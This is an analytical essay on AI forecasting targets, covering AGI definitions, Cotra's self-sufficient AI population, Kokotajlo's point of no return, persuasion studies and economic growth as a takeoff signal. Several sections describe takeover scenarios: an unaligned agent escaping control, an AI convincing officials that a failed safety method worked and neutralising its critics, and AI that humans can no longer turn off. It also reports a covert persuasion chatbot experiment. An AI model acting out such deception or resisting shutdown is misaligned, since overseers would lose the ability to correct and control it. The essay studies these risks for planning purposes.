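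The disagreement is partly about which quality makes an AI "general". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks breadth is enough. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He complains to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, which is a separate matter. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but too narrow to be general, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, cares more about efficient learning. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another early promoter, finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself and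 lacks a creative spark.

Test scores do not settle whether Astra is AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, where an AI must work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warns that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI. The AGI Society points out that a different, more capable model produced the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify the proof. A definition that counts all of a company's systems together would include that result, but one that requires a single general system would not count it in Astra's favour.

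The writer Dean Ball had earlier claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She replied that Opus 4.5 could not do some useful things that people can do, such as run a vending machine at a profit, and that AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Similar weaknesses were still turning up in September. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco, run by an AI, that lost $62,000 in its first four months after falling behind on the rent and approving staff leave indiscriminately. The claims of September 2026 look premature by the charter's wording, because doing most economically valuable work includes running small businesses and doing physical jobs, though AI met any definition that requires only breadth years earlier.

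Cotra does not find this dispute very interesting, and she tries to avoid the term "AGI". Companies have clearly built things that are fairly general and fairly intelligent, so the term, she writes, "practically begs to be watered down". People tune out phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks", and different readers take them to mean wildly different things. She thinks it is better to identify an extreme capability by describing in detail the consequences that made it worth forecasting.

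### A self-sufficient AI population

Cotra instead proposed the arrival of a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the AIs might make copies by running their software more efficiently on existing chips. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, build power stations and repair whatever wore out. They would also need to find substitutes for materials that ran short and make new scientific discoveries.

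Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She means that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, AI would probably go on living and growing for centuries. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find this absurd. She sees that as an advantage of the definition, because it reveals a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides.

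The event depends on how AI is deployed as well as on what it can do. AI might be able to run and repair every power station while companies still employed people to do it, and if those people died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots in time. This seems like a flaw by Zach Stein-Perlman's suggested standard, that a good forecasting target should depend only on the AI itself, but Cotra considers it "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do all of it, because that would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. She wants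 the forecast to reveal when someone disagrees with her about the future by expecting a much longer delay.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has this disagreement with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk. He gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He had said earlier that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Most of the gap between their dates therefore comes from their views about the physical world, and a definition that covered only cognitive work would have hidden much of it.

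Lee's main evidence is the slow spread of robots that already work. Six years before the debate, he watched sidewalk robots deliver lunches at a university and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots have worse hands than people and break down too often, and that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable machines. He also doubts that AI would have the unwritten knowledge of the people who keep chip factories running. Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their AI rather than their hardware, and that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because it is profitable. She also considers a route that needs few robots, in which superintelligent AI develops tiny self-replicating machines. Lee's examples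 are good evidence that hardware spreads slowly under human management, but weaker evidence about the world Cotra is forecasting, in which AI does the engineering.

Because nobody can test self-sufficiency by removing all the people, Cotra suggests mapping the whole chain of AI production and counting how many people it still needs. She guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions. As that number fell, AI would reach weaker milestones that she thinks may be more useful for policy, such as an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could sustain by following instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks even that arrangement would need far more people, because mines and telephone poles are scattered across the world. Cotra also expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the system and nobody can tell whether AI could manage without them.

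She chose the event because she is professionally interested in whether AI could take over the world. AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, so self-sufficiency has to come before AI-caused extinction. A takeover could come earlier, because AI might control the world while still relying on people for physical work.

### The definitions side by side

The forecasts in this table come from different people and depend on different conditions, so the gaps between the dates do not show how far apart the events are.

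| Event | What it depends on | How to check it | A recent forecast and its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI (Cotra's growth definition) | AI's ability, and how the economy would respond to it | Estimate the growth that AI would cause if people used it wherever it was profitable | 50% by 2052 (Cotra, 2020) |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Ability at "most" valuable work | No agreed test | An internal system by the end of 2026 (OpenAI executives, September 2026) |
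| HLMI | Ability and cost at every task | Look for any task that people do better or more cheaply | 50% by 2047, if science continues undisrupted (AI researchers, October 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | Ability and cost in every occupation | Look for any occupation that people do better or more cheaply | 50% by 2116 (AI researchers, October 2023) |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Ability and cost in non-physical work, being on sale, and the panel's opinion | Ask whether most of the panel agrees that it exists | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 (April–May 2026) |
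| PASTA | Ability at all the work needed to speed up science and technology | Look for faster research that needs no people | About 50% by 2060, for TAI with PASTA mainly in mind (Karnofsky, 2021) |
| Superhuman coder | Ability, speed and cost at coding | Compare it with a leading company's best engineers on the same work | Median of 2030 (Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, 2025) |
| Automated coder | How much AI adds to coding compared with human engineers | Estimate how much AI speeds up programmers | 60% by January 2030, if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible (Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, mid-2026) |
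| Self-sufficient AI population | Ability, robots and factories, and how far companies have deployed AI | Count the people that AI production still needs | More likely than not by early 2036 (Cotra, January 2026); less than 10% within 20 years (Lee, 2026) |

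## The point of no return as the event to forecast

TAI, HLMI and the automated coder are all things that AI might do or cause. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argues that people who work on AI risk should instead forecast a change in their own position, the point of no return, which he describes as the day they "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He kept having to explain the idea, often to people planning their careers, so he wrote it down. The argument runs roughly as follows:

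1. People use timelines to decide which plans are worth starting.
2. A plan to reduce AI risk pays off only if the people behind it can still change the outcome when they finish.
3. They could lose that ability years before an AI rules the world, and years before familiar milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AGI.
4. They should therefore plan around the date when they would lose it.

Few people would dispute that a plan has to pay off before the point of no return. But the claim that this point comes years before an AI takeover needs defending. If people kept most of their influence until the week of the takeover, a forecast of the takeover would be just as useful to a student choosing a degree.

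Kokotajlo quotes Toby Ord making the same point about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change, for example, arrive so late that people could lose the chance to prevent a collapse long before it happened, so Ord advises them to "focus on the time of action". He still reasons this way in his 2026 essay for Forethought. He chose civilisation-wide change as his threshold because many plans need to produce results before it, and he expects it to disrupt those that haven't.

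In a later edit to the post, Kokotajlo distinguished AI-induced points of no return from those with other causes. A nuclear war or a pandemic could also end people's influence over AI. Forecasts of AI progress cover only the AI-induced kind, but someone deciding whether to start a doctorate should allow for all of them.

The post describes the point of no return both as the loss of the ability to reduce risk and as having "significantly less influence" than before. These descriptions don't quite match, because someone whose influence falls by a third has significantly less of it but can still do a lot. When critics pressed him, Kokotajlo chose something close to the stricter reading, in which people's remaining influence "mostly dries up".

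### Three ways to run out of influence early

In the post's first example, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to give it aims its makers would endorse. Rivals will soon have their own version, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and nothing could oppose it except the first company's unaligned system. The released AI might need years to conquer the world, but people could no longer change the result. This depends on rivals being close behind and slow to persuade. If a treaty with inspections were already in force, a company with the same AI might still have time to change the result.

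The point of no return could also come without any AI system being capable of taking over. Many weak, narrow systems might become entrenched in the economy and make a great deal of money, while their capabilities improve faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. The profits would create too much opposition for anyone to slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power. People would then wish they had done more safety research, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

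Kokotajlo also imagines AI that is still weak at everything except persuasion. In his scenario, the factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and every question becomes a fight between political tribes. Governments and AI companies never take AI risk seriously because these fights absorb their attention. Alternatively, the community of people worried about AI breaks up or gets worse at finding the truth.

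The entrenchment and persuasion scenarios have opposite implications. One is a reason to build a political movement early, while the other suggests that politics will ruin the discussion. When a reader asked about building a movement, Kokotajlo answered that starting one can easily do more harm than good. At the time, he preferred to keep AI risk out of mainstream politics, where he expected two extreme agendas to fight and careful compromises to lose. The reader replied that if even one of two parties took the issue seriously, it would get proper attention about half the time instead of never.

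### Entrenchment and the politics of slowing AI

Kokotajlo has since made his case to a much wider public. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario gave its authors' best guess, at each stage, of what would happen next. *AI 2040*, a newer essay from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, with the United States and China agreeing to a slowdown that each could verify. AI companies would disclose everything except their models' weights (the trained parameters) so that outsiders could check their work.

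The authors would have little reason to propose any of this if they thought the point of no return had passed, but their hopes are modest. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. The obstacles listed in the article include a gridlocked Congress, global competition, tensions with China and a Trump administration that had only just come around to the idea of AI safety.

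These obstacles only partly resemble the entrenchment scenario. Rivalry between countries fits the scenario of the isolated superhuman agent better. In the entrenchment scenario, resistance to slowing AI comes from the profits of AI already in use, and it becomes harder to overcome as AI spreads. An administration that begins to take safety more seriously while AI is spreading has moved in the opposite direction. Resistance to slowing AI is clearly strong, but these obstacles do not show that it has become permanent.

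### What the persuasion experiments found

The persuasion scenario is the easiest to compare with evidence, because researchers have measured how well AI changes people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

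The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win cash bonuses. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversations, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, it still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate test, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

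AI won the debates largely by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. For anyone worried about public reasoning, this is more troubling than the size of the average effect.

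Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

These participants had agreed to a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it normally for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and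 some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift is within the margin of error.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. This rarity explains only part of the result, since the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received an argument because of the instruction. Users also rated this chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

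The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the open conversation, because the researchers measured it immediately and the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that most of it would fade within a year. But Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instruction mild. A company could use a stronger instruction or train a model specifically to persuade, though users and outside auditors would then notice the persuasion more easily.

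Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of a quarter to a half would help a campaign but hardly transform politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that superhuman persuasion is happening, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to AI. This counts against the scenario, though a successful covert operation might leave little evidence.

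One detail of the scenario has already turned out wrong, because AI became good at programming and mathematics as well as persuasion. The central worry is harder to test. Kokotajlo has explained that he expected propaganda and censorship to get cheaper and more effective until ideological conflict kept governments and technology companies from handling a difficult new problem. He did not have cult-building chatbots in mind. A sceptic asked why the same reasoning wouldn't have predicted a point of no return from radio, television or the internet. Kokotajlo replied that radio and television did partly enable totalitarianism, and that public reasoning has become extremely bad before and could again.

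No experiment on attitudes to basic income can settle that dispute. The results do suggest that mass persuasion would be a slow and expensive way to destroy a society's judgment. They are weaker evidence about small groups, because a few hundred officials and executives who consult an AI all day about AI policy would give it far more chances to persuade them than these voters did.

### A six-year plan

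The choice of event can change a decision even when the forecasts behind it stay the same. Suppose a student can spend six years training as an AI safety researcher, or take a one-year course and start on less ambitious work. The student accepts Ord's forecast in the Forethought essay, which gives TAI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, about 20% within five and 50% within twelve. Linear interpolation gives about 24% within six years, so the long training has about a 76% chance of ending before TAI.

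As an illustration, if the point of no return comes halfway between today and TAI, the 50% chance of TAI within the next twelve years means a 50% chance of reaching the point of no return within the next six.

| Plan | Chance of finishing before TAI | Chance of finishing before the point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| One-year course | 97% | 93% |
| Book (five years, by Ord's estimate, to have an effect) | 80% | 59% |
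| Six-year training | 76% | 50% |

A student who plans around TAI should choose the long training if it would make the work at least 1.3 times as valuable (97 divided by 76). For a student who plans around the point of no return, the threshold is about 1.9. Even that is too low, because the calculation counts a plan as a full success if the student's influence runs out a month after graduation. Adding a 1% chance each year that a war or pandemic ends the student's influence first would lower the 50% to about 47%.

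The result depends on the assumed gap between the point of no return and TAI. If the point of no return came three quarters of the way to TAI, the long training would have a 67% chance of finishing in time. A small gap is plausible for Ord's version of TAI, which he defines partly as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. People might keep much of their influence until shortly before such AI arrived.

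A larger gap is more plausible for definitions that require economic effects. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. In most of the futures he predicts, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy.

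Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the long training looks bad whichever of the two events is used. Ord reads the forecast as giving AI at the level of top experts a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term and a further 35% chance during the next, which ends in January 2033. Training that started now would end at about that time, so it would have a 37% chance of finishing before expert-level AI arrives, and a smaller chance of finishing before the point of no return if that comes earlier.

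### The first potential point of no return

The qualifiers "first" and "potential" make Kokotajlo's event more useful for planning. The first potential point of no return is the earliest date at which people could lose most of their influence, whether or not they lose it then.

Suppose that in 2030 an AI company will have a system with a 30% chance of permanently escaping human control. If it doesn't escape, governments will hand much of their military over to AI in 2034, with a 50% chance of permanently losing control. The first potential point of no return is then certain to come in 2030. The actual point of no return has a 30% chance of coming in 2030, a 35% chance of coming in 2034, and a 35% chance of coming in neither year, so its median is 2034.

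Work on controlling the company's system has to be ready by 2030, even though the system will probably not escape. A planner who looked only at the median date for actual loss would have that work ready four years too late. The qualifiers also make the forecast less circular. The date of actual loss depends on how well people manage the risk, and they want the forecast so that they can manage it better. The date when loss first becomes possible depends less on their success, though they could still delay it by slowing AI down.

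Both qualifiers have problems. Almost anything has a tiny chance of happening, so a forecaster would have to set a minimum, such as a 5% chance of permanent loss within a year. Some kinds of work can also still be useful if they are finished after the date. In the example, research on military AI that is ready by 2032 still has a 70% chance of being needed.

### Does the point exist?

Zack Davis, reviewing *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* on the forum LessWrong, agrees that people can prevent an outcome only by acting before it happens. He objects that Kokotajlo treats the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it exists only relative to some means of intervening.

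He asks when it becomes too late to stop a falling 1 kg ball from hitting the ground. The question has no answer until someone specifies how they would stop it. In free fall the ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb X kg·m/s will catch it for the first X/9.8 seconds. A net rated at 19.6 kg·m/s puts the point of no return at two seconds, and one rated at 49 puts it at five. Nobody can use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because it depends on the net's strength.

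AI can also have more than one point of no return. Another commenter on the forum wrote that it is already too late to stop the spread of AI that understands human language, but not too late to stop machines from taking over every step of making computer hardware. Even a single fictional story can have several such points. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, one reader put the point of no return at the moment the company clears the AI Agent-4 of suspicion. If nobody had caught Agent-4, the reader would have put it earlier, when people made decisions such as spending too little computation on checking the AI.

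Kokotajlo agreed with Davis that the point of no return depends on who is planning, and answered that he had defined it relative to a "we", a group whose influence could shrink. This definition specifies whose influence counts but not how the group can intervene. A forecaster could specify both, for instance by forecasting the last year in which an agreement between the United States and China could still stop the training of a superhuman system.

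Davis was not satisfied, because he doubts that influence is simple enough to have an identifiable turning point. He thinks a pessimist should place most of the loss of influence in the past: some when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some even when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

Kokotajlo replied that he measures loss from the influence people have now, so the point cannot already have passed. For someone in 2010 it might have been the founding of OpenAI, while for someone today it is still ahead. This deals with past losses, but it makes the date depend on when the question is asked. Suppose a group loses 15% of its remaining influence every year, so that half is gone in a little over four years. In 2026 the group would put its point of no return in 2030, but by 2030 it would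 have moved the date to 2034. The point would always be about four years away, even after twenty years, when the group would have only 4% of its original influence. Forecasts from different years are therefore comparable only if they state the year from which they measure loss.

The same example shows why the concept is awkward to apply to gradual loss. A plan that takes four years leaves the group with 52% of its influence, and one that takes five leaves it with 44%. Under a cutoff at half, the shorter plan would pass and the longer one would fail, though they differ very little. Weighting each plan by the influence that remains when it ends would be better. On that basis, six years of training would be worth choosing over a one-year course only if it made the student's work about 2.3 times as valuable.

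Kokotajlo's post mentions that influence may fade over several years and may already have begun to fade. Davis objects that the post treats this as an afterthought, when the gradual loss is what really happens and any single date only approximates it. A defender of the post read the date as a toy model that separates preventing an outcome from the outcome itself, much as the last chance to deflect an asteroid differs from its impact. Kokotajlo was happy to add the label "toy model", though he didn't think most readers needed it.

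Influence may also grow. One reader pointed out that people trying to shape AI today have little knowledge to guide them, and may be able to do more as they learn. Ord raises the opposite possibility, that they could lose much of their influence for reasons other than AI itself. If many years pass without the dramatic effects that people warned about, the public may stop listening to them.

### Soft and hard points of no return

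A LessWrong essay from late 2025 distinguishes a hard and a soft point of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off but won't want to, because the systems are too deeply involved in the economy, the military, geopolitics or even people's romantic lives. According to the essay, the soft point will probably come first and will be about as hard to reverse.

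The soft point is close to Kokotajlo's entrenchment scenario, but it adds dependence and affection to profit as reasons to keep AI running. In a small example of this, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because people liked it. One commenter thought the soft point had clearly passed already. That seems too strong on this evidence, since OpenAI could still withdraw the model after restoring it.

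Another commenter questioned whether unwillingness can count as a point of no return, because political will comes and goes. If AI destroyed enough jobs and governments did little for the people who lost them, voters might elect a party that promised to stop AI. Xi Jinping might decide that nobody should build superintelligence and commit China to preventing it. The author answered that the soft point means a more permanent condition, in which AI has captured governments so thoroughly that they have no independent will to govern.

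This makes the soft point a point of no return, but also much harder to recognise. A government that has lost the capacity to want restrictions on AI would behave the same way as one that just doesn't want them, possibly for years. The hard point is easier to define, though the only conclusive test would be a failed attempt to turn the systems off.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Stein-Perlman notes that the only way to forecast the point of no return is to forecast narrower events. Kokotajlo took this approach in a discussion of Bio Anchors, where he listed separate ways AI might learn a task that would bring about the point of no return. For example, the task might need only short training episodes, or a team of AI systems might split it into easier parts.

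Suppose a forecaster gives three such routes chances of 15%, 10% and 5% by 2032. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 27%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, it could be as low as 15%. The forecaster must also estimate how much influence people would lose in each case, and leaving out a route makes the total too low. A forecast of the point of no return therefore combines the uncertainty in the forecast for each route with uncertainty from these other sources.

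It is also unclear how anyone could check such a forecast. Around the start of 2022, Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance that an AI-induced point of no return would come within five years. He said that if it didn't seem to have happened by then, he would count that against his short timelines, though other developments might shorten them again. Those five years are almost over, and there is no agreed test for whether the event has occurred. His group still proposes international agreements, which suggests its members think they have some influence left, but a pessimist could reply that people lost their last real chance in 2024 and haven't noticed.

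Even in hindsight, it may be unclear whether or when the point of no return passed. If AI takes over in 2035, historians could date the takeover, but they would still have to work out what people could have done in 2027 or 2031 by trying harder. If everything goes well, people may have kept their influence throughout, or they may have lost it and been lucky.

A planner can still use a forecast like this to act early, without knowing exactly when the point of no return will come. But forecasters who never learn whether they were right cannot improve, and readers can't tell whose forecasts to trust. Forecasters can partly fix this by publishing dates for narrower events that people can check, such as the first time a company tries and fails to withdraw a widely used AI system, and by stating how much influence would be lost with each.

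## Why economic growth may come too late as a signal

Economic growth looks like a good early warning of the point of no return. Governments publish it every quarter, and AI powerful enough to take control from people should be able to make a lot of money first. In December 2020, two months after his post on the point of no return, Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that this warning could easily come too late. He made two claims:

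- An AI-induced point of no return is reasonably likely to come before gross world product (GWP) starts growing noticeably faster than usual.
- Forecasters should not use growth to define AI timelines or takeoff speeds. A takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from being useful to being dominant.

Growth can be the wrong way to define AI timelines even if it doesn't come after the point of no return. If the point of no return always came ten years after growth took off, a forecast of growth would give planners the wrong date, but growth itself would be an excellent warning sign. Kokotajlo conceded that the point of no return might come at the same time as the acceleration, or years later. He took this uncertainty as further evidence that growth is only loosely connected to what matters. In a later review of *Against GDP*, he wrote more firmly that the point of no return would probably come first.

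### Why the point of no return could come first

Kokotajlo doubts that anything except AI could speed up the world economy within twenty years, and thinks space mining, fusion power and 3D printing are all unlikely to do so. Faster growth would therefore be caused by AI and come some time after it. An AI-induced point of no return would also come after the AI that caused it, but perhaps after a different delay and as a result of different abilities.

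Suppose AI that could speed up growth arrives in 2030 and takes six years to spread through the economy. AI that could end people's influence arrives in 2032 and takes one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2033 and faster growth in 2036, even though the economically useful AI arrived first. The two events would coincide only if the arrival dates and delays happened to add up to about the same date, and Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects that.

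He also objects to forecasting AI from economic trends, which he compares to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures. The comparison goes a little far, since temperatures do give some information about how much fuel people have burned. But temperatures respond late and are affected by many other things, and his main complaint about growth is that it has the same problems.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect a shorter delay before the point of no return. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. To transform the economy, AI has to replace many workers, so it must cost less than they do. But an AI that costs a million dollars a day might still be worth running as the power behind a political faction. Companies also need years to design products, build factories and displace established rivals. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and Kokotajlo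 suspects politics can move faster than war.

An AI with harmful aims could win without conquering anything, by neutralising its opposition, which Kokotajlo described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. If its developers' safety method had failed, the AI would only have to convince officials that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably already be saying so. This looks harder now than in 2020, because concern about AI has spread well beyond that group.

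Growth could also stay normal because rival superpowers kept their best AI to themselves. Or research might speed up so much that dangerous AI arrived before factories had been built to produce earlier inventions. Kokotajlo argues that the more such scenarios there are, the more likely it is that one of them happens before growth accelerates.

One objection is that AI could be useful in even more ways than it could be dangerous, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that speeding up the whole economy means automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that one dangerous ability could easily be among them. Simple arithmetic gives this some support. If people need all tasks in fixed proportions, and the workers freed from 30% of them move to the other 70%, output rises once by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 43%. Spread over ten years, that would lift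 growth from 3% to nearly 7% a year, still short of the 9% that Kokotajlo gave elsewhere as an example of noticeable acceleration. Over five years it would lift growth to about 11% a year, so whether the acceleration is noticeable depends on how quickly automation happens.

The delay in adoption and the hoarding by superpowers don't apply to Cotra's definition of TAI, which assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable. But an AI that was brilliant at politics and too expensive for ordinary work could still cause a point of no return without meeting her definition. Kokotajlo conceded that her wording is much better than dating timelines to the first year in which GWP doubles.

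### The example of European conquest

Kokotajlo's main historical example is the European empires. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts on the coasts of Africa and Asia. Historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to about 1760, and Kokotajlo thinks world growth really picked up around 1850. He thinks nobody in the year 1000 could have known whose culture would dominate the world, but that by 1700 this was fairly clear, and people outside the West could do little to change it.

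Kokotajlo used the example to respond to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had compared the arrival of powerful AI to an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. If the comparison holds, something like the colonial conquests would happen before growth accelerated. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the comparison, partly because it isn't clear what in colonial history corresponds to a failure of AI alignment.

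A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that European economies were already growing unusually fast by 1700. The evidence was mostly about population, which is a rough guide to output in that period because extra output mainly fed more people. Kokotajlo answered with a world output series from Wikipedia. Most of that series, as Kokotajlo had noted in research for AI Impacts, comes from estimates that the economist J. Bradford DeLong published in 1998. The table gives average annual growth, with the output figures calculated from that series.

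| Period | UK population | World population | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% | 0.27% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% | – |

Kokotajlo first argued that growth of 0.14% a year was not unusual, because his series included faster spells, such as 0.47% a year in the half-century before 1350. The commenter replied that short bursts are common when populations have plenty of resources, but that growing for so long was unusual. Growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in 500 years. From 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, it would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, while the usual estimates are nearer 50. Kokotajlo then conceded that the case now gave him less support for a gap between the point of no return and growth.

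The two were partly using different tests for acceleration. Kokotajlo had plotted his dates on a model by the economist David Roodman in which world output follows an ever-steepening curve, with a median forecast of infinite output in 2047. On a curve like that, output can stay on trend while growing faster than ever. Someone in 1700 would have seen no break from the trend, even though the growth rate had more than doubled since the Middle Ages.

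The commenter suggested a modern equivalent in which US output doubles in 15 years and then doubles again in 7, and observers recognise a new era only at the end. Growth would give some warning then, but Kokotajlo pointed out that respectable economists might dismiss it as recovery from a pandemic or a recession until about the fifth of the seven years. He also accepted that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than GWP, since growth would probably speed up there first.

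### Growth as a measure of takeoff speed

In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling needs average growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history. Growth of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in successive years, followed by 100%, would count as slow, because output would have grown to about 2.6 times its starting level in the four years before the one-year doubling. A jump in annual growth straight from 3% to 300% would count as fast.

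Christiano argues for using economic growth as a measure because much faster growth is one of the simplest of the many effects extremely powerful AI would have. He considers it a good indicator of the others, including large military advantages. He also expects that before anyone can build AI able to take over the world, someone will be able to build a slightly worse version and make huge profits from it. In addition, growth figures are published by statisticians with no stake in the argument, and a company can't fake an increase in world output the way it can train a model to do well on a test.

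Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, debated this with Christiano in 2021. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its usual path until the world abruptly ends. He thinks law and bureaucracy would stop weaker AI from doing much for the economy. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but they must then wait for permission to sell it. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for AI to help make semiconductors, solar panels, robots and mining equipment. Neither man is certain of his view. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

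The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that even steady progress in AI could appear suddenly in the growth figures. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and doubles its production every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After four years, AI's production has grown sixteenfold, but total growth has risen only from 3.1% to 4.4%. After eight years, it is 19%. Growth would rise sooner if AI greatly increased what human workers could produce before it could replace them. A commenter on the post doubted that AI would do this, because the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

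Output statistics can also hide large differences in technology. Another commenter imagined AI making half of a standard basket of goods much cheaper and leaving the rest almost unchanged. A $100 basket would cost $55 if half of it became ten times cheaper, and just over $50 if that half became 10,000 times cheaper. The statistics would barely differ between two technologies that are a thousandfold apart.

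Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which he thinks Christiano's definition gives the wrong answer. In the first, profitable but weaker AI has alarmed everyone for years, and many groups have built varied systems. A more powerful, dangerous AI then brings about the point of no return before the robots and self-driving cars invented earlier have spread widely enough to raise growth. People had plenty of warning, but the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's definition because growth later jumps from 3% to 300%. In the second, a government requisitions the country's computing centres and suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year, it replaces few workers, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. This takeoff counts as slow because the economy speeds up gradually afterwards.

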